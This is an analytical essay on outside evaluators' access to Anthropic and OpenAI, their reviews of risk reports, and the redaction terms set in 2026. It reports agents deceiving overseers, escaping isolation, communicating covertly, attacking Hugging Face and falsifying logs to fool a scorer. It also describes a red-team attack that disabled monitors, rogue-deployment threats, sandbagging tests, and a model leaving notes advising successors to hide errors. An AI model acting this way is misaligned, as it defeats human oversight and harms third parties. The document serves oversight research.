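Anthropic had the right to redact or veto METR's review. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and could tell people that it was working on a review, so a veto would have been noticeable. In the end, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

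### The evidence on automated research

METR's most critical review covered a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. A model that could do the work of researchers might greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable model it had made.

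The argument went roughly like this:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for other fields.
2. Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. It is therefore not close to fully automating research in the fields that matter, which is enough to treat the risk as low.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for the second step. METR (2026) found in its original review that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

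The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what was wrong with the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even 16 answers of this kind would not have shown that the chance was very low.

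Three employees first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. After contacting these five, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If anyone had underestimated the model by misreading the question, nobody would have found out. Confirmation bias can enter a safety case this way without any dishonesty. Even after the follow-up, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

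The wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic told them at the top that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in its safety policy. It put the crucial question in a table labelled as covering abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR was also sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI helps their work, because of its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

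Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. If AI agents wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction of research, the field would not be fully automated. Progress could still become massively faster and bring the same dangers. METR also thought Anthropic should argue explicitly that AI research would show signs of danger earlier than fields such as biology. The report mostly assumed this, though METR considered it likely.

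The objection about acceleration became more pressing later in the year. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much deeper access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In May, METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it used evidence from outside the report to reach that conclusion. It had tested the model itself, and it knew of no public reports that anyone had used the model to automate a key field. Months of public use are fairly strong evidence on this question, because many people want a model that can do a researcher's job and would probably have noticed if they had one. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if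 it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Readers who look only at the summary table could easily miss how serious this criticism was. The table shows "agree" beside the main claim and no critical issues, although METR thought Anthropic had failed to make its case. METR reserves the label "critical" for issues that would make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It didn't use the label here because its outside evidence had already persuaded it that the conclusion was right.

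METR's updated review kept the conclusion that the evidence was inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted respondent and a sentence that made the survey result sound stronger than it was by omitting the word "modest", so it removed both issues from the review. It said it no longer had a problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and it again recommended the original review. For future surveys, it suggested a larger sample, neutral wording, and an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%.

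This is the weaker kind of unsafety argument. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but allowed METR to publish it without redactions. That is good evidence that the company will tolerate public criticism of its reasoning. It is less informative about how Anthropic would treat a review that called one of its models dangerous, because METR accepted the company's overall conclusion in all three cases.

The same right of veto still applied in the autumn, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal report. That month, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access and agreed that they could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

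### METR's own risk report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies periodically and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Because these assessments do not depend on a product launch, METR can also examine models that employees already use but the public has never seen.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first result. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose.

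METR chose the danger to investigate. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might use its access to the company's computers to launch copies of itself that keep working after its assigned task ends. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. The table draws on the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

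| Question | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Companies' accounts of internal use, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges | They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
| Motive: would they try something harmful? | Real incidents, information about training, companies' own experiments | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power. |
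| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Information on model design and monitoring, tests with reasoning switched off, an attack on Anthropic's monitors | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and a capable attacker could disable or fool them. Reading the agents' reasoning was likely to work. |

In one of the eight challenges, the agents had to try to hack METR's infrastructure. On the question of motive, the report documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes one in which an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had got its answer.

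METR gave little weight to benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. This partly avoids the problem it had found in Anthropic's alignment tests, since an agent in the middle of real work has less reason to suspect a test. But METR could only count incidents that somebody had noticed and was willing to report. These incidents can show that agents sometimes deceive people, but not how often, and they would leave out the most successful deceptions.

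For the opportunity question, a METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic and attacked its monitoring software, acting as a hostile model would. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately. A model has to do that kind of planning in its written reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard.

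That conclusion depends on how developers design their models. METR had information that each company's most capable model could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Under some newer designs, models write down less of their reasoning. Adopting one would weaken METR's best reason for thinking that monitors could catch a rogue deployment, and an outsider without access to the design might not know about the change.

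METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust, meaning that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

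In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and carried out the attack on Hugging Face over several days. Business Standard reports that they had also found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another. The incident makes METR's concern about agents acting beyond human control seem justified, though it doesn't quite match what METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself for a test.

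### What the companies could still control

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a near-final draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on the reviews, over which Anthropic held a veto, because METR could publish a conclusion that all four companies disliked. The conclusion it did publish was unflattering to them.

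The companies also had control over the evidence because any of them could withdraw without any public notice, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote its private reports before that point, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth started and left. In this one respect, the terms were worse than those for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reviews, where METR could tell the public that a review was under way.

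The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that it removed a number of interesting supporting details without flagging them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what was relevant. In the pilot sabotage report, by contrast, Anthropic marked every cut where it occurred.

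METR says openly that it accepted these terms because it depends on strong working relationships with the companies. It says this dependence affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to fight. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful writers would cut such claims, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard.

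METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which was probably a bigger loss for readers. They learn that the quality of monitoring varied, but a regulator or board member would want to know which company had the worst monitors. A finding about all four companies together also puts less pressure on any one of them to improve.

For this report, the lack of an approval right probably matters more than the companies' option to leave, since all four stayed to the end. The option to leave could be a bigger problem in later rounds. If agents become more capable of sustaining a rogue deployment, METR's private reports will become more alarming, and the company with the worst report will have the strongest reason to leave.

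A reader of METR's Substack post argued that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's account largely supports this. It takes no payment for its risk assessments but still felt pressure to keep the companies happy. Refusing their money therefore does not by itself make an evaluator independent. METR says it stands by its conclusions. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and wants future assessments to set clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

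## METR's team inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The essay also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI promised something similar. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic said its embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

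The main reason to work inside a developer is that testing a finished model can miss a lot, partly because models can often recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) called for deeper access for that reason. It also wants outsiders to review training runs, where a tendency to scheme would develop. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could. But spotting scheming takes different skills from building models, and companies do not compete on it, so a specialist team could apply what it learned at one developer to the next. The team could also read sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing secrets.

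Developers also use models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it still had not released in November. Someone testing only Anthropic's public products would not have seen these models.

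METR had worked inside the company before, when one of its researchers spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

### The October terms

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

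Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, so Anthropic has to expect a public objection if it removes something merely because it is embarrassing. Anthropic had more control earlier in the year, when it could have vetoed METR's entire review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

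The categories include customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but press accounts differ on how they restrict METR. CNA lists them as grounds for redaction, which would let METR read the material but not publish it. Reuters' later story describes them as off limits to METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* includes both descriptions.

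The difference matters most for architecture, because METR's Frontier Risk Report relied on design information to judge whether monitors could catch a rogue deployment. CNA mentions only "certain" architecture details, so the team may still see some of what it needs. Legal privilege could become a problem after an incident, because companies often have lawyers run the internal investigation.

The terms followed a dispute over publication. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared published findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Another said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also help in judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

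METR published its own proposal the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Press attention may have helped METR get better terms, though the talks could already have been moving toward them.

### SecureBio and the lower tiers

METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators.

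| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. If SecureBio concludes that the chapter is badly wrong, it will need Anthropic's permission to say so publicly.

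Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Starting small is reasonable, since the subject is weapons and a company might want to see how a new partner handles secrets. But the prospect of better terms gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy when deciding how critical to be. METR worked under a veto for about a year before it got better terms.

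Anthropic also chooses who enters the scheme, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about the evaluators' independence.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published the results of a long investigation inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the possibility that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further. This would bring new risks sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it down.

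According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. They also met often with two Anthropic researchers who METR believed knew the most at the company about measuring acceleration.

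METR's summary of the data it could use, which is reproduced by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- measures of training compute and of how efficiently Anthropic used it
- headcount, and which staff members had contributed to which advances
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
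- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents

In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

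That figure depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR results from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

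METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found such reports hard to interpret. Overall progress had only doubled, so either people greatly overestimate the help they get or most of the extra work does little to improve the models.

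METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in this finding. A team that had to leave after three weeks might have published one of the views METR later abandoned.

Outsiders could not have seen some of this. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models' scores make that much harder to believe. METR's team at least did not go in looking for this result, since thezvi points out that it had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined METR that year, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

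Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

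Anthropic's public wording was not false, but it left out doubts relevant to the early warning threshold in its own safety policy. METR thinks the July models may already have crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who read her colleagues' assessment, wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. METR's evidence is more relevant to how soon a dangerous model might arrive than to whether Anthropic already had one.

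### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. According to thezvi, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR used. NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

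Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

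This is a good argument for some secrecy, but it's very hard for an outsider to test, because a company that cared only about its commercial lead would remove much the same material. METR saw what Anthropic removed and could have said which cuts it thought excessive, but the stated terms gave it the right to disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

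The redactions make the report less useful to other critics. Someone arguing that Anthropic should slow down can cite METR's estimate but cannot defend it in detail if the company disputes it. thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the unredacted report. Giving Congress that version would let a second group check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors, if Congress could keep the report confidential.

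Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish a conclusion that sounds alarming. But it was preparing a public share offering for later that month, possibly the largest ever, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast may attract investors even if it frightens safety researchers. There is no evidence that this influenced the redactions, but readers can learn little from the report about how Anthropic would treat a finding that was bad for business.

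### Which agreement covered the assessment

The October terms limit redactions to narrow categories and let METR contest them. However, METR's notice at the top of the November assessment gives Anthropic the right to redact "any non-public information", so at first glance Anthropic seems to have broken the terms within three weeks.

The assessment was almost certainly done under an earlier arrangement. McCandlish wrote that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators. The dates support this, since METR's staff started a month before Amodei's essay and two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. The heavy redactions therefore do not breach the October promise, which this report did not test.

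The October terms might have produced a much fuller report, because headcount and training compute are neither customer data nor legal advice and do not obviously count as architecture. However, the press accounts only give examples of what could be redacted, and may not list every category. If the terms also allowed redaction of secrets that would help other developers, most of the same redactions would be permitted.

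The terms of METR's other work for Anthropic that autumn also varied. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR's October review of the misalignment section of the August risk report was still subject to a veto. The companion review published on 5 November carried the same broad redaction right as the assessment. Readers have to check the terms of each report to know how much control Anthropic had over it.

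### Accenture, a paid evaluator with other business

Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator in September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Accenture differs from METR mainly in its financial ties to Anthropic.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. METR, which is funded by donations, received only free tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage) for the November assessment. It used most of them to analyse data. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A critical finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own business as well as its relationship with a client. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected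 to embedded evaluators having other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

The arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their pollution auditors. Accenture is far larger than those auditors, so losing Anthropic as a client would be unlikely to ruin it, and it has a reputation to protect. But QinetiQ was also a substantial company, and it still signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. The arrangement would be more reassuring if Accenture had to publish its criticisms or if someone other than Anthropic chose the firm.

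Anthropic has practical reasons for paying an evaluator, since few non-profits can do this work and a large consultancy can supply more people. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. According to Punto Informatico, evaluators must be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. Accenture would not meet the funding condition.

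It is also unclear how much access Accenture's team will have at Anthropic. In October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Accenture may not have the same access as METR or be able to publish without permission, even though Anthropic calls it an embedded evaluator.

### Whether six people are enough

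Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process, he said, while METR's group would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He still thought the arrangement was better than none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped such arrangements would become standard.

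The November assessment gives a rough idea of what six people can do. One question took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, even with extensive help from Anthropic's staff. At that rate, a team of six could handle about two such investigations at a time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three areas: the acceleration of research; internal incidents, including whether training hides evidence of worse misalignment; and whether a developer's agents could get away with serious harm. Six people might just about cover all three over several months, but would have little time left for anything unexpected.

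The comparison with banks is also weak because bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. A longer contract or a larger team would not change that. The published accounts of the terms don't cover what would happen if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a report it disliked.

METR's investigation of incidents involving Claude should provide a harder test. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR was already investigating by early October, and The Indian Express treats that inquiry as separate from the November assessment. METR's list of updates on 23 November contained no report on these incidents, but the list is incomplete, as it also omits the November assessment. The October terms bar Anthropic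 from vetoing METR's findings on incidents, but this investigation began before Anthropic announced the terms, so that protection may not apply.

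## Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate one of its incidents while its staff were still working out what had happened. Three researchers spent six days at its offices in the summer of 2026. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations for longer work on its models, training and monitoring.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to message each other, although the company had meant to isolate them. Hundreds of them then worked together to break into the developer platform Hugging Face.

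*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) is the outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was a METR contractor. As usual, METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After reading the team's first report, OpenAI invited the team back to clear up how the company had put the data together, and after the second report, to look at a more complete set of records. By the end, the team had the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The team had thought a label that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit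 that it usually meant an agent that had organised much of the work.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the team found were small tests, and the stated motive was always to trick the scorer rather than a person.

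This is useful to anyone arguing that a system is unsafe. A safety case that treats each agent as a separate risk must now account for a documented case of hundreds acting together. One that relies on reading agents' logs must include reasons to trust the logs.

The team could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated tampering. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, and Wijk and colleagues call the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also run in the cybersecurity test. This overlap is awkward, although OpenAI could hardly have let the team send the transcripts to a competitor's model.

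The investigators also could not explain why many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not question the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

The agreed scope left out much more. OpenAI and the team settled on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover:

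- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the team could not investigate either.

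An argument that OpenAI's agents are unsafe would need answers to most of the excluded questions. METR estimated that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Six days was therefore too short to answer them all. The question of a broader pattern came up again in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The August report can neither support nor refute that allegation.

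OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The team's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators stand by those conclusions but admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

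OpenAI also published its own report on the incident. The outside team had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the two documents do not confirm each other.

### Four agreements

Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one principle, OpenAI should have time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published.

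OpenAI then announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had given detailed advice on testing what models can do, but it did not try to settle how outsiders should assess misalignment.

| Assessor | Question | Staff and duration | Access | Audience |
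|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone notice? | Six people, four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and code, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Apparently not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
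| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? Do the monitors hold up under attack? | Apparently not announced | For that run: checkpoints, samples of training and test sessions, monitoring records | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, team size apparently not announced | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | The public, for released models only; a board committee gets everything |

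METR's assignment is the most likely to reveal something unexpected, because METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within the chosen training run and the agreed access. Training is also a good place to look, since agents were using message boards during training two months before the attack. But the first phase covers only one run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

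Goodfire's work has the least to do with arguing that a system is unsafe. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI, which makes it an odd choice to argue against OpenAI.

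Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published an unusually full account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about any internal model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a serious problem in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and oversees OpenAI, but it could not tell the public. The August investigators, by contrast, could publish their findings about an internal model,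 though subject to a very broad redaction right.

### Apollo's four claims

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had to work out for itself what terms such as "basic situational awareness" meant. Apollo chose to write down the statements it would test before starting. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or its successors. To continue developing frontier AI safely, it argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

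1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not show that the model tends towards it.
3. No model attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

The agreement with OpenAI uses nearly the same four claims. Each of Apollo's claims helps an outsider work out what evidence would refute it and which records to ask for. An outsider would hardly know where to start if the company said only that a new coding agent was safe to use in-house because it would not turn against its overseers.

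To challenge the claim about training, Apollo could search for sessions in which the model disabled a check or hid a mistake and got a high reward for it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI is providing the results of training runs, with the rewards and whatever reasoning is available, so Apollo will have the records it needs for this search. OpenAI has already disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo could check whether the model got higher rewards when it left these notes.

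Training records also help with the claim about tests. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of the AI safety group Palisade Research has argued that only these records can show whether a developer trained its model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. If the developer did, a good score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

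One convincing act of subversion in a realistic test would seriously weaken the claim about tests, but a clean result is much weaker evidence for it. Apollo faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. It led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples, so it may have answered correctly because it thought it was being tested.

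The claim about internal use is the boldest, because a single attempt in the logs would refute it. Finding no attempts is reassuring only if the claim about detection also holds, since a model might plan without writing its plans down, or falsify its own record as some agents did in July. Apollo could test detection separately by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many of them OpenAI's monitors miss.

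Refuting any of the four claims would establish that OpenAI had not shown its models to be safe, but not necessarily that they were dangerous, since a model may have learned nothing from one rewarded lie among a vast number of training sessions. An attempt during real work would be stronger evidence of danger.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Even if it finds no subversion in those models during those periods, it won't be able to say that subversion never happened. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it looks bad.

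### The attestation rule

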